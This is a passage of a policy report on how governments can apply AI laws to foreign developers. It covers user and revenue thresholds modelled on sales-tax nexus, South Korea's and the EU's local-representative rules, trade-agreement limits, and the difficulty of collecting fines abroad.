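Many states apply the threshold to sales in the current or previous calendar year. A seller that passes it in February 2027 remains covered until the end of 2028, even if it sells nothing more in the state. Other states use the last twelve months or the last four quarters. According to the Sales Tax Institute's *Illinois Drops Transaction Count Economic Nexus Threshold*, Illinois has let remote sellers deregister since January 2026 if their sales have not exceeded $100,000 in a twelve-month period. They must still monitor their sales in case they have to register again.

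States also vary widely in how long they give sellers to register. In 2022 a seller had to register in California on the day it passed the threshold, while in Michigan it could wait until the following January. NCSL notes that tax software can't alert a business the moment it passes a threshold, so a seller required to register immediately may break the rule without knowing it. NCSL recommends allowing at least 60 days. The South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 43* (2025) gives sellers until the start of the first month that is at least 30 days away. A business that passed the threshold on March 15 would have until May 1, as the Sales Tax Institute's *South Dakota Senate Bill 43 Sets New Compliance Timeline for Remote Sellers* explains. An AI developer needs longer, since it may have to run tests and write a report.

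GAO heard of sellers that limited their sales in some states to stay below the threshold. If an AI law applied at 500,000 users, a developer could do the same by closing registration at 499,000. If compliance costs $400,000 a year and each extra user brings in $2 of profit, the developer would need 200,000 more users to cover the cost of passing the threshold. A legislature can weaken this incentive by adding duties in stages, perhaps requiring a notice to users at 100,000 users and a safety report only at 500,000.

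### A sample clause

A country of 52 million might write its nexus threshold like this:

> (1) This Act applies to a developer if, at the end of any month,
>
> (a) its local revenue for the previous twelve months is more than $6 million, or
>
> (b) its local users for the previous six months average more than 500,000 a month.
>
> (2) "Local revenue" means the full price customers in this country pay for products that include the developer's models. It includes sales by any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that shares an owner with it. The developer must convert other currencies at the central bank's average rate for the twelve months.
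>
> (3) "Local user" means a person who, while in this country, sends at least one request in a month to a model that the developer runs, directly or through another company's product, whether or not the person pays.
>
> (4) The developer must make a reasonable estimate of its local users from information it holds or its business customers give it. It must leave out automated accounts, and duplicates that it can recognize.
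>
> (5) The developer's duties begin on the first day of the first month that starts at least 90 days after the end of the month in which it passed either number. They end once it has stayed at or below both numbers for twelve months in a row.

The user and revenue thresholds are equivalent for a service that earns $12 per user per year. A chatbot that costs $20 a month reaches $6 million in annual revenue with only 25,000 subscribers, so the user test matters mainly for services that are free or very cheap.

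Suppose a Toronto company launches a free chatbot in the country in January. It has 150,000 local users that month, then 250,000, 400,000, 600,000, 800,000 and, in June, 950,000. It passes 500,000 in April, but its six-month average at the end of May is only about 367,000. At the end of June the average is 525,000, which is over the threshold. Ninety days later is September 28, and the company's duties begin on October 1. Under South Dakota's 30-day rule, they would have begun on August 1. The averaging protects a company that has one unusually busy month, but it also means that this chatbot has more than half a million users for about six months before any duty applies. The legislature could shorten the wait for simple duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine.

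The company keeps 950,000 users until November, when it ends the free service and charges $20 a month. Only 40,000 people stay. Its six-month average falls just below 500,000 at the end of January, but the subscriptions bring in $800,000 a month, and by the end of June the company has earned $6.4 million from them. That puts it over the revenue threshold before it has spent twelve months below both numbers, so its duties continue.

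The clause does not cover a developer that only publishes open weights, so the legislature would need a separate rule for the local companies that deploy such models.

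## Requiring a local representative, as South Korea does

A regulator needs someone to contact once a foreign developer passes a law's thresholds. Some laws therefore make the company appoint a local representative, a person or firm inside the country who deals with the regulator on its behalf. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is the closest working example for AI. Korean laws on telecommunications and personal data had already used such representatives for years, as the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) notes in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*.

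### Two layers of coverage

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It sets no minimum, so a Toronto company with fifty Korean users has to tell them that its chatbot runs on generative AI, just as a company with five million does. Korea bases its jurisdiction on the effect inside the country, so it doesn't need a minimum to establish nexus.

Article 36 uses numbers for a narrower purpose, to decide which of these companies must appoint a representative. It applies only to a company with no address or business office in Korea. A decree under the Act lists four triggers, and any one of them is enough:

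- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year
- an average of at least one million users a day in Korea over the last three months of the previous year
- a past fine for disobeying an order from the Ministry of Science and ICT to suspend a service or correct a violation.

A legislature that copied these figures as the threshold for its whole law would exempt many companies that Korea covers.

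### Does the revenue have to come from Korea?

The revenue triggers apparently aren't limited to Korean sales. In the summary by the lawyer 이, only the user count refers to Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, which reported the ministry's briefing on the draft decree, described the 1 trillion won as annual sales "based on headquarters". It is less clear that this description applies to the AI-service trigger, but the published summaries don't limit that trigger to Korean sales either.

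The two revenue triggers measure a company's size worldwide, whereas South Dakota's $100,000 threshold counted only sales into the state. Suppose a Toronto company earns 12 billion won a year from AI worldwide, of which 50 million won (under $40,000) comes from Korea. It has to appoint a representative in Korea, although local sales that small would have fallen below South Dakota's threshold. Another company that earns 9 billion won, all of it in Korea, and has 900,000 Korean users a day does not need a representative. Only the user trigger measures how much business a company does in Korea, as South Dakota's test did for sales into the state.

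The decree converts foreign revenue at the previous year's average exchange rate, so the thresholds change in dollar terms from year to year. *South Korea AI Basic Act* (US International Trade Administration) put 1 trillion won at $662 million, while *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) put it at $751 million in November.

The user trigger takes effect slowly because it is based only on user numbers from October to December of the previous year. If a free chatbot from a small company launches in January 2027 and has three million Korean users a day by March, its developer does not need a representative until 2028.

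Under the fourth trigger in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company would have had to appoint a local representative once the ministry asked it for data after an incident with its AI service. In the final decree, this trigger applies only after the company has disobeyed an order and the ministry has fined it. That is less useful, because a local contact would help most while the ministry is investigating the incident and delivering the order.

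### What the representative does

The representative has three tasks. It submits the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for the most advanced AI systems. It can ask the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as "high-impact", meaning it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in areas such as hiring, lending and medical care. It also helps the developer carry out the duties for high-impact systems, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date.

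This leaves the representative little to do for many chatbots. The safety reports concern only systems trained with at least 10^26 operations and, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), only those that also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on basic rights. The representative's tasks do not include telling users that they are dealing with AI, the duty that the International Trade Administration considers the most immediate issue for foreign companies.

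The three tasks also do not expressly include accepting orders or legal papers for the developer. The law firm Cooley expects the representative to answer government inquiries, and the ministry clearly wants this too, but drafters in other jurisdictions should write it into the statute.

Any person or company with an address in Korea, including a law firm, can be the representative. The representative need not be Korean, though the ministry's help desk expects someone who can communicate easily in Korean. The developer reports the representative's name, address, telephone number and email to the ministry and publishes the same details online.

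If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, Article 36 treats the breach as the developer's own. For example, a developer can't avoid responsibility by blaming the law firm that represents it for submitting outdated documents. The rule doesn't cover the firm's other work.

A company that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of 20 million won, about $15,000 at November's exchange rate. The Act allows up to 30 million, but the decree sets the fine at 20 million for a first, second or third violation. The lawyer 이 considers this strict because a company can't expect leniency the first time. The fine looks mild for a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, since it would be 0.002 percent of that revenue. New York's penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register would exceed the Korean fine in just over two weeks.

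The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, ending in January 2027 at the earliest. Until then it will generally not investigate or fine companies, except in cases of serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation. The fourth trigger will therefore rarely apply during this period, since a company can't meet it without a fine.

### Who has appointed one

In May 2026, Son, a reporter for the Korean news site DigitalToday, found that Anthropic was the only foreign AI company to have reported a representative. It had named its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea, and put forward a legal executive at its headquarters. A ministry official told Son that OpenAI had the same duty, and that the ministry had deferred punishment but not the obligation.

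By August 7, Anthropic was still the only company to have completed the process, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026) in ZDNet Korea. Google had filed and was correcting its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to hear why they were late and urge them to file.

People in the industry told the reporter that a formal contact did not seem urgent because the companies had been talking to the ministry since before the law took effect, and that some may be waiting to see whether the rules change. The official who spoke to Son said companies were still working out how much authority a representative should have, and worried less about the fine than about how complying with Korean law would affect their contracts and their position under international law. If the official is right, a larger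 fine alone would not solve the problem. The ministry would also have to define the representative's powers more clearly, and a government agency has commissioned a study to do so.

OpenAI acted faster under Korea's privacy law. Since October 2025, that law has required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to name the subsidiary as its representative. Existing companies had until April 2, 2026, and OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on April 1. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI already had a representative under the privacy law and only had to replace it. The privacy regulator had also set a firm date and written to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to recommend the change.

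### When the company has a Korean subsidiary

Article 36 applies to companies without an address or business office in Korea. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service, so a developer with a Korean subsidiary may still need a representative if its headquarters abroad runs it.

The ministry's reading makes sense, because a subsidiary that only sells advertising may know nothing about the parent's safety tests and have no power to answer for them. That reading also stops a company from escaping the duty by opening a small sales office. But the Act can be read differently, and the International Trade Administration describes the duty as particularly relevant to companies "without a local entity". A legislature that wants the ministry's result should specify that a subsidiary's office counts as the developer's own only if the subsidiary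 runs the service.

All three companies in the compliance record have Korean subsidiaries, so their slowness shows how large companies with business interests there respond to a weak penalty. It is weak evidence about a developer with no people or property in Korea, which would have even less reason to file.

A bill that Cho In-chul, a member of the National Assembly, and others proposed in May would require companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint it as their representative, as the privacy law does. Companies would also have to report a change of representative, name a responsible person, and keep a contact available at all times. Appointing the subsidiary helps the regulator because the parent controls it, whereas a law firm may only pass messages on, but this requirement would not affect companies that have no Korean subsidiary.

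### A similar rule for consumer protection

From January 21, 2027, Korea's consumer law for online sales will also require large foreign sellers and platforms to appoint a representative. Lee names Apple, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI among those affected. The requirement applies to a company that had worldwide sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, or averaged at least one million Korean users a month over that year's last three months. It can also apply to a company that breaks the law, causes or threatens serious harm to consumers, and receives an order from Korea's Fair Trade Commission to hand over information.

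The user threshold looks the same as the AI Basic Act's but is much easier to reach, because it counts monthly rather than daily users. A chatbot with two million Korean users a month and 500,000 a day would meet the consumer threshold but not the AI Basic Act's. The third trigger is closer to the ministry's abandoned draft, since an order for information is enough even if the company has not paid a fine.

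The representative will also handle consumer disputes, legal notices and investigations. Companies must appoint one by January 21 despite a three-month grace period, and an official told Lee that the commission would immediately investigate those that don't. The commission explained its guidelines to Alibaba, Temu and OpenAI on October 28.

OpenAI will then need a representative under three Korean laws, each with its own regulator. It could presumably use its subsidiary under all three laws. A legislature that adds another such requirement should let companies file a single form that covers every law, since separate filings add expense without making the company easier to find.

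### Criticism from both sides

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, wants Korea to drop the revenue and user thresholds. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) argues that a company's size and location do not show how risky its AI is, and that oversight should depend on whether a system is high-impact, whoever provides it. It also argues that singling out foreign firms creates loopholes for domestic ones.

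The point about foreign firms is weak. Korean developers have the same duties to warn users and manage risks. Article 36 requires foreign companies to provide an address in Korea, which the ministry already has for Korean companies.

ITIF's argument about size is stronger, because the thresholds fit the representative's tasks poorly. A foreign retailer with 2 trillion won in revenue and a shopping chatbot must appoint a representative, who may have nothing to report. A foreign startup that earns 8 billion won from software for screening job applicants doesn't have to appoint one, even if Korean employers use the software to reject thousands of people. Making high-impact status a trigger would extend the requirement to the startup.

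High-impact status would be a poor sole trigger for requiring a representative. One of a representative's jobs is to ask the ministry whether a system is high-impact, so a developer that wrongly decided its system was not would have no representative to correct the mistake. The rule might also leave out general chatbots with millions of users. Korea could keep the user threshold and also require a representative for high-impact systems.

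Min (2025), in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, makes the opposite complaint. After seeing the draft decree, Min, a privacy lawyer, called the law largely "an empty shell". In Min's view, the thresholds would spare all but the largest technology companies, and the fines were nominal and would not apply during the grace period. Min expected most of the actual regulation to come from the privacy law.

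Min is probably wrong about the thresholds. If the 10 billion won of AI revenue can come from anywhere in the world, a startup with about $8 million in annual sales and a few Korean customers has to appoint a representative. The criticism of the fines is better supported. More than six months after the law took effect, only one foreign company had registered a representative, although doing so requires just a form and a name. The ministry would answer that it meant the first year for guidance and that companies are talking to it informally. That is a reasonable defense for 2026, but the slow registration gives the ministry little reason to make the grace period much longer.

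### Europe's rule without a minimum

Article 54 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires a foreign company to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. Article 22 sets a similar duty, on a later timetable, for high-risk systems such as those that score loan applicants. Neither article has a revenue or user minimum, so even a two-person company in Toronto needs a representative before it supplies a general-purpose model to its first EU customer.

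Europe's representatives also have more to do than Korea's. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the developer has drawn up the technical documents and met its other duties, keeps copies for ten years, and gives them to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The AI Office can write to the representative instead of the developer. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Korea holds the developer responsible for its representative's mistakes, while Europe also expects the representative to act as a check on the developer.

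These extra duties cost money, because a firm that might have to report its client will want to inspect the client's work and will charge for it. If the firm charges €10,000 a year and the Tallinn customer pays €6,000, the Toronto company will probably turn the customer away. Korea's thresholds exempt most companies of that size.

The two laws also treat open-weight models differently. Europe exempts a developer that releases its model under a free and open license, unless the model poses systemic risk. The publisher of a very powerful free model therefore needs a European representative even if it has no revenue. In Korea, the same publisher needs a representative only if somebody can show that it has a million daily users there, or if it has been fined.

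| Rule | Revenue that triggers the duty | Users who trigger it | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, AI Basic Act | 1 trillion won in total, or 10 billion won from AI services | 1 million a day in Korea | A fine for disobeying an order |
| Korea, consumer law from January 2027 | 1 trillion won worldwide | 1 million a month in Korea | An order for information after a harmful violation |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | No minimum | No minimum | Placing the model on the EU market |

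### Do trade agreements forbid this?

Many trade agreements restrict local presence requirements. Under Article 12.5 of the US-Korea Free Trade Agreement, in force since 2012, neither country may require the other's service suppliers to open or keep a representative office or any form of enterprise in its territory, or to live there, as a condition of supplying a service across the border. The agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada has almost the same clause, and so does the Pacific trade agreement that includes Japan and Australia.

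Chambers' legal guide *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) calls Article 36 of the AI Basic Act a "local presence rule". Korea has a good answer to the conflict this label suggests. An American developer can hire a Seoul law firm as its representative, and a contract with a law firm is not an office or enterprise of the developer's own. Korea could also argue that the appointment isn't really a condition of supply, because a developer without a representative risks a fine but can go on serving Koreans. That argument is less convincing, since any legal duty that comes with selling a service looks much like a condition, and it would fail completely if Korea blocked companies that had no representative.

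The agreement also contains exceptions for measures that a country needs to enforce legitimate laws, including laws on safety and privacy. The United States could reply that Korea doesn't need a local representative, because a named contact in California who answers email would be enough. Korea would have to explain why it wouldn't be, and the companies' delays in giving it even a formal contact would help its case.

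The bill that favors subsidiaries comes closer to violating the agreement. It would apply only to companies that already have a subsidiary, so it wouldn't force any company to open one. But it should let a company that closes its subsidiary appoint a law firm instead. Otherwise Korea would be requiring the company to keep an enterprise there, which the agreement also forbids.

An American developer would have to persuade its own government to bring such a complaint, because the clause operates between the two countries. The clause also applies to new US state laws that affect a developer in Seoul. But under American law, only the federal government can ask a court to strike down a state law for breaching the agreement.

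### Drafting the duty

A country that has already adopted local thresholds for its AI law could add a clause like this:

> (1) A developer that this Act covers must appoint a local representative before its other duties begin, unless it has an office in this country. (2) A developer below the thresholds must also appoint one if it supplies a system that people in this country use to decide who receives a job, a loan or medical care. (3) A subsidiary's office counts as the developer's office only if the subsidiary runs the service. (4) The representative may be any person or firm with an address in this country, including a law firm. (5) The representative must accept notices and orders for the developer, answer the regulator's questions, and keep a copy of every document that this Act requires. A notice that reaches the representative counts as reaching the developer. (6) The developer may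 name the same representative under this Act and any other law that requires one.

Paragraph 2 covers the job-screening startup that Korea's thresholds miss. It also covers some very small suppliers, so a legislature worried about their costs could let them name a contact abroad and require a local one only if they fail to answer. Paragraph 4 keeps the duty within the usual trade clause by letting the developer hire someone instead of opening an office. The regulator would gain an address and a person who must reply, but a hired law firm would hold none of the developer's money for the regulator to collect.

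## Enforcing the duty when the developer has no local assets

When a foreign developer ignores a fine, the regulator has to find money it can legally take. A developer with no local office may still have some. If local customers subscribe through an app store, the store owes the developer a share of their payments, and a local court may be able to order the store to pay the regulator instead. A developer whose chatbot is free earns nothing locally, so the regulator would need help from courts in the developer's home country, and those courts would usually refuse.

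### Why foreign courts won't collect

Courts in many countries will not collect another country's taxes. The English judge Lord Mansfield stated this principle in 1775, and it is now called the revenue rule. English courts applied it in 1955 to reject India's tax claim against a company in liquidation, and in 1963 Canada's Supreme Court refused to enforce an American judgment for income tax. Canada and the United States have since agreed by treaty to help collect each other's taxes in some cases, but the treaty does not cover fines under an AI law.

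Courts treat foreign penalties in much the same way. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish an offense against the public from laws that compensate a private person for harm. A fine for failing to publish a safety report is clearly a punishment. Most American states have adopted a uniform act on enforcing foreign judgments that excludes judgments for taxes, fines and other penalties. American courts therefore enforce foreign judgments against local assets mostly for private parties, such as an unpaid supplier.

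A legislature can make some use of this distinction by letting injured residents sue for compensation under its AI law, since a foreign court is more likely to enforce their judgments than the regulator's fines. But this hardly helps with a duty to publish a report, because few residents could prove that a missing report caused them any loss.

US states can much more easily enforce their judgments in one another's courts. The Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the judgments of the others, and in 1935 the Supreme Court held that this includes judgments for taxes. If South Dakota had won a tax judgment against Wayfair, courts in Massachusetts, where the company has its headquarters, would have had to enforce it.

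Collecting a penalty is less certain, even between states. Wisconsin fined a Louisiana insurer for failing to file an annual statement about its business, and in 1888 the Supreme Court refused to help the state collect. The 1935 decision left the question of penalties open, and in 1970 the Court repeated that states need not enforce each other's penal judgments. Failing to publish a safety report closely resembles failing to file an annual statement, so Vermont might have trouble collecting a fine in California, although it could still take any money the developer had in Vermont.

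The sales tax analogy is much weaker for a developer in another country. Even if a nexus threshold brings a company in Seoul under Vermont's law, Korean courts don't have to enforce a Vermont court's judgment.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation, but it did not fine them.

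The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and the website stayed reachable at first. Anyone in Italy could also run DeepSeek's open-weight models without dealing with the company.

DeepSeek later cooperated with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not warn people clearly enough that it could generate false information. The authority closed the case in January 2026, without a fine, after DeepSeek made binding promises to improve its warnings. That settlement did not lift the Garante's order. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative in February 2025, paused new downloads, and resumed them in April after changing its privacy practices. A company that denies a country's authority may still comply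 when doing so is easy and it wants users there. Improving warnings takes little work, whereas keeping Italians' data out of China could mean rebuilding the service.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It says it has no customers in the European Union, so a threshold based on local users or revenue would not cover it. European regulators relied instead on the GDPR's rule for companies that monitor people's behavior in the Union.

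| Country | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Early 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not obeying the first decision | Spring 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

Regulators in four EU countries have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. The company called the Dutch fine unenforceable. None of the four regulators had announced a payment by October 2025, when the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. Managers who might want to visit Europe have more reason to fear a criminal case than the company has to fear a fine. The Dutch regulator had also said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible.

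Clearview did contest the British fine, and a tribunal overturned it in October 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities the tribunal considered outside the law's scope. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that Clearview's work was related to the monitoring of people in Britain, even if its customers did the monitoring, and that serving foreign governments did not exempt a private company. It sent the rest of the case back to the lower tribunal.

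Clearview appealed again. The appeal raises questions about the GDPR's territorial scope (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*), and the court scheduled the hearing for October 19 to 21, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview denies that it monitors behavior and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). British law does not let the regulator collect the fine until the appeals are over, so Clearview has not yet had to pay. Even if the regulator wins completely, it will have established only that the law covers Clearview, and it will still have to find assets in Britain or persuade an American court to help.

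### Britain's fines on 4chan

4chan is an American message board with no staff or property in Britain. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, decided that the Act covered 4chan partly because of what the site had told advertisers. According to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), 4chan had claimed over 20 million monthly visitors and said that more than 7 percent of its users were British, which suggests about 1.4 million people. This is fairly close to *Wayfair*, because 4chan had a large local audience and used it to sell advertising.

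Ofcom first fined 4chan in October 2025, imposing £20,000 for not answering two requests for information (*Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users*, 2025). Daily penalties added £6,000. In March 2026, Ofcom fined it another £450,000 for the lack of age checks, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content, and £20,000 for missing terms of service (*4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026). New daily penalties of up to £800 could run until June 1, adding at most £48,000.

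4chan has refused to pay. When Ofcom renewed its demand for the £520,000, the site's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

In August 2025, 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington. They argued that Ofcom's demands violated their constitutional rights and objected that it had emailed its notices instead of using the legal assistance treaty between the US and the UK (Katten, *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster*). On September 15, 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because American law generally protects foreign governments and their agencies from being sued. He did not decide whether the demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America (Curcio, 2026, *4chan,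 Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

The judge nevertheless suggested that Ofcom would have difficulty. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes remarks that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, it might eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money. Byrne represents 4chan, and "defeat" overstates what Dawes conceded, but his prediction about American courts is probably right. An American AI developer could make similar arguments against a foreign fine, particularly if the foreign law required it to publish something.

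Other British fines have been almost as hard to collect. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, reported 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two had paid, and their payments came to £135,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Griffiths explained that Ofcom had begun with small, risky services, mostly abroad, and expected larger companies to be more likely to pay.

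Fine payments are also an incomplete measure of compliance. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, repeats a report that four of the fined sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. Byrne claims that of roughly 200 American platforms that received orders from Ofcom, only four refused, all of them Byrne's clients. If that is roughly correct, far more companies respond to a regulator than the payment record suggests, though some may have responded only by leaving.

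### Blocking the service

A regulator that can't reach the developer can often put pressure on local companies instead. Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) lets Ofcom ask a court to make payment and advertising companies stop serving a site. If those measures have failed to prevent significant harm or would probably fail, Ofcom can ask the court under section 146 to restrict access to the site. In January 2026 Ofcom said it could seek to block X over its chatbot Grok but would have to clear a "high bar", according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*.

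A developer can also defeat an application for a blocking order by blocking the country's users itself. Ofcom (2026) described this problem in July, in a case about an American forum linked to suicides in Britain. Ofcom had fined the provider £950,000 in May and was preparing to apply for a blocking order when the provider closed the remaining route by which most British users could log in. That ended the breach, and Ofcom needed to prove a continuing breach to get the order. The law did not allow a blocking order just because the fine was unpaid.

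Griffiths suggested that Parliament let courts order blocks in advance, in case a site later reopens, and block companies that don't pay their fines. Advance orders would suit an AI law, because a developer can switch a chatbot back on in minutes. A block for nonpayment is harder to justify once the developer has left, since the law has already protected local users from the service. The better argument for such a block is that it would make other developers take fines more seriously.

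Blocking a service can also get a company to comply. In August 2024, X closed its Brazilian office during a dispute over orders to suspend accounts, and a Supreme Court justice ordered internet providers to block the platform, which had more than 20 million Brazilian users. X returned in October after naming a legal representative, obeying the orders, and paying fines of 28.6 million reais (about $5 million). The court had also frozen the bank accounts of Starlink, another company Elon Musk controls, so Brazil had more leverage than it would have over a developer with no local assets.

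Users can use a VPN to get around a block on the developer's website, and the block doesn't stop a local company from offering the same model in its own product.

### App stores, cloud companies and customers

App stores are easier to regulate because Apple and Google have property in most large markets. Congress relied on this in its 2024 law against TikTok, under which app stores and hosting companies faced penalties of up to $5,000 per American user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the penalties could in theory have reached $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025 and restored it the next month, after the government assured them that they would not be penalized.

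A US state would find it harder to enforce the duty through app stores. Montana tried to fine app stores $10,000 a day for offering TikTok, but in November 2023 a federal judge suspended the law, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment and the Commerce Clause and intruded on foreign affairs. A state would have a better chance if it only required stores to check that a developer had registered.

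Cloud companies can check who their customers are, keep records, and cut off those that break the law. Ansari notes that this is simpler for training, where a few large customers book long jobs, than for everyday use, where requests are numerous and often automated. Monitoring individual requests would also expose users' private conversations. A local duty on cloud companies has no effect on a developer that runs its model on its own servers abroad. Ansari assessed 20 ways to oversee models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable, state-backed operator.

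The regulator can also act against the developer's local customers. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using Clearview, without needing Clearview's cooperation. Customers may then press the developer to comply. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, explain that European companies pass legal requirements to foreign suppliers through contracts, for example by demanding test results and the right to audit. Their example is a European lender that relies on credit scores produced in Lagos. If the supplier breaks its promises, the lender can sue for its losses, and a foreign court is more likely to enforce that claim than a regulator's fine. But a small customer may have no power to make demands of a large developer, and a free chatbot's users have no such contract.

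### Public contracts and access to the market

A government can refuse to buy from developers that ignore its law. In early 2025, Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices for security reasons. Refusing to buy is one of the legally safest tools for a US state, because the dormant Commerce Clause generally doesn't restrict a state's choices when it buys for itself. But in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts purchasing law that penalized companies doing business in Burma, because it conflicted with federal sanctions. Countries that have joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement must also treat one another's suppliers fairly. A purchasing ban puts little pressure on a developer that sells only to consumers.

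The broadest tool is to make market access conditional on compliance. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The developer then has to weigh the cost of complying against the value of its European business. A recall would be much less effective for an open-weight model, since nobody can retrieve downloaded copies.

### Large markets and small ones

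Suppose compliance in each jurisdiction costs a developer $5 million a year, and each user brings in $10 of profit a year before that cost. The developer needs 500,000 users in a jurisdiction to break even there. A country with 5 million users brings in $50 million, so its threat to exclude the developer is serious. Vermont, with 50,000 users, brings in only $500,000, so the developer would do better to leave. If Vermont accepted a report the developer had already written for California, the extra cost might be low enough for the developer to stay.

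A company's withdrawal from a market can be temporary. On March 31, 2023, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI, which had no office in the European Union at the time, blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. Meta's withdrawal of news from its Canadian platforms has lasted much longer. It began in August 2023 in response to a law that would have made Meta pay publishers.

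Regulators should decide in advance whether they would accept a developer's withdrawal from their market. Withdrawal largely solves the problem if the main concern is that a chatbot gives local children dangerous advice. But it would not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack a local hospital, and the regulator would lose its leverage over the developer.

### Retaliation by the United States

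A developer's home government may also object, as the United States has done repeatedly over digital taxes. Canada's 3 percent digital tax was close to an economic nexus rule, since it applied to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and more than 20 million Canadian dollars of certain digital revenue from Canada. On June 27, 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later, just before the first payments were due, Canada agreed to drop it. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, so it had much more to lose than the tax would have raised. Britain kept its 2 percent digital tax when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

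The pressure extends to regulation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. That November, South Korea promised in a joint statement that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies. In December the United States denied visas to former European commissioner Thierry Breton and four others it accused of promoting censorship.

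In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the president's tariff powers, ruling that the emergency law behind many of his tariffs did not authorize them. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 still allows tariffs against unreasonable or discriminatory foreign rules, but only after an investigation. Tariff threats are therefore still credible, though the government may need longer to carry them out.

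Congress is considering another kind of response in two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, which according to Tsai would let Americans sue foreign regulators like Ofcom in federal court. Both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. In November, the British lawyer Graham Smith wrote in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) that American politicians still regarded British and European online safety laws as overreaching.

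A legislature can't rule out retaliation, but it can make retaliation harder to justify. Thresholds that apply equally to local companies are easier to defend than ones set just high enough to cover only American firms. A modest reporting duty also gives the US government less reason to object than a tax or a fine based on worldwide revenue.

### When the developer does not reply

A regulator could proceed in this order:

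1. Collect evidence that the developer exceeds the threshold, such as its own statements to advertisers or figures from app stores.
2. Send a notice through the official channel that its home country recognizes, as well as by email, and set a deadline. This avoids the dispute over service that 4chan raised.
3. Ask the home country's regulator and the developer's largest local customers to help make contact.
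4. Issue a decision with reasons and a right of appeal. If it includes a fine, ask a court to collect it from local companies that owe the developer money.
5. Stop public purchases, and require app stores, payment companies and business customers to stop dealing with the developer after a fixed date.
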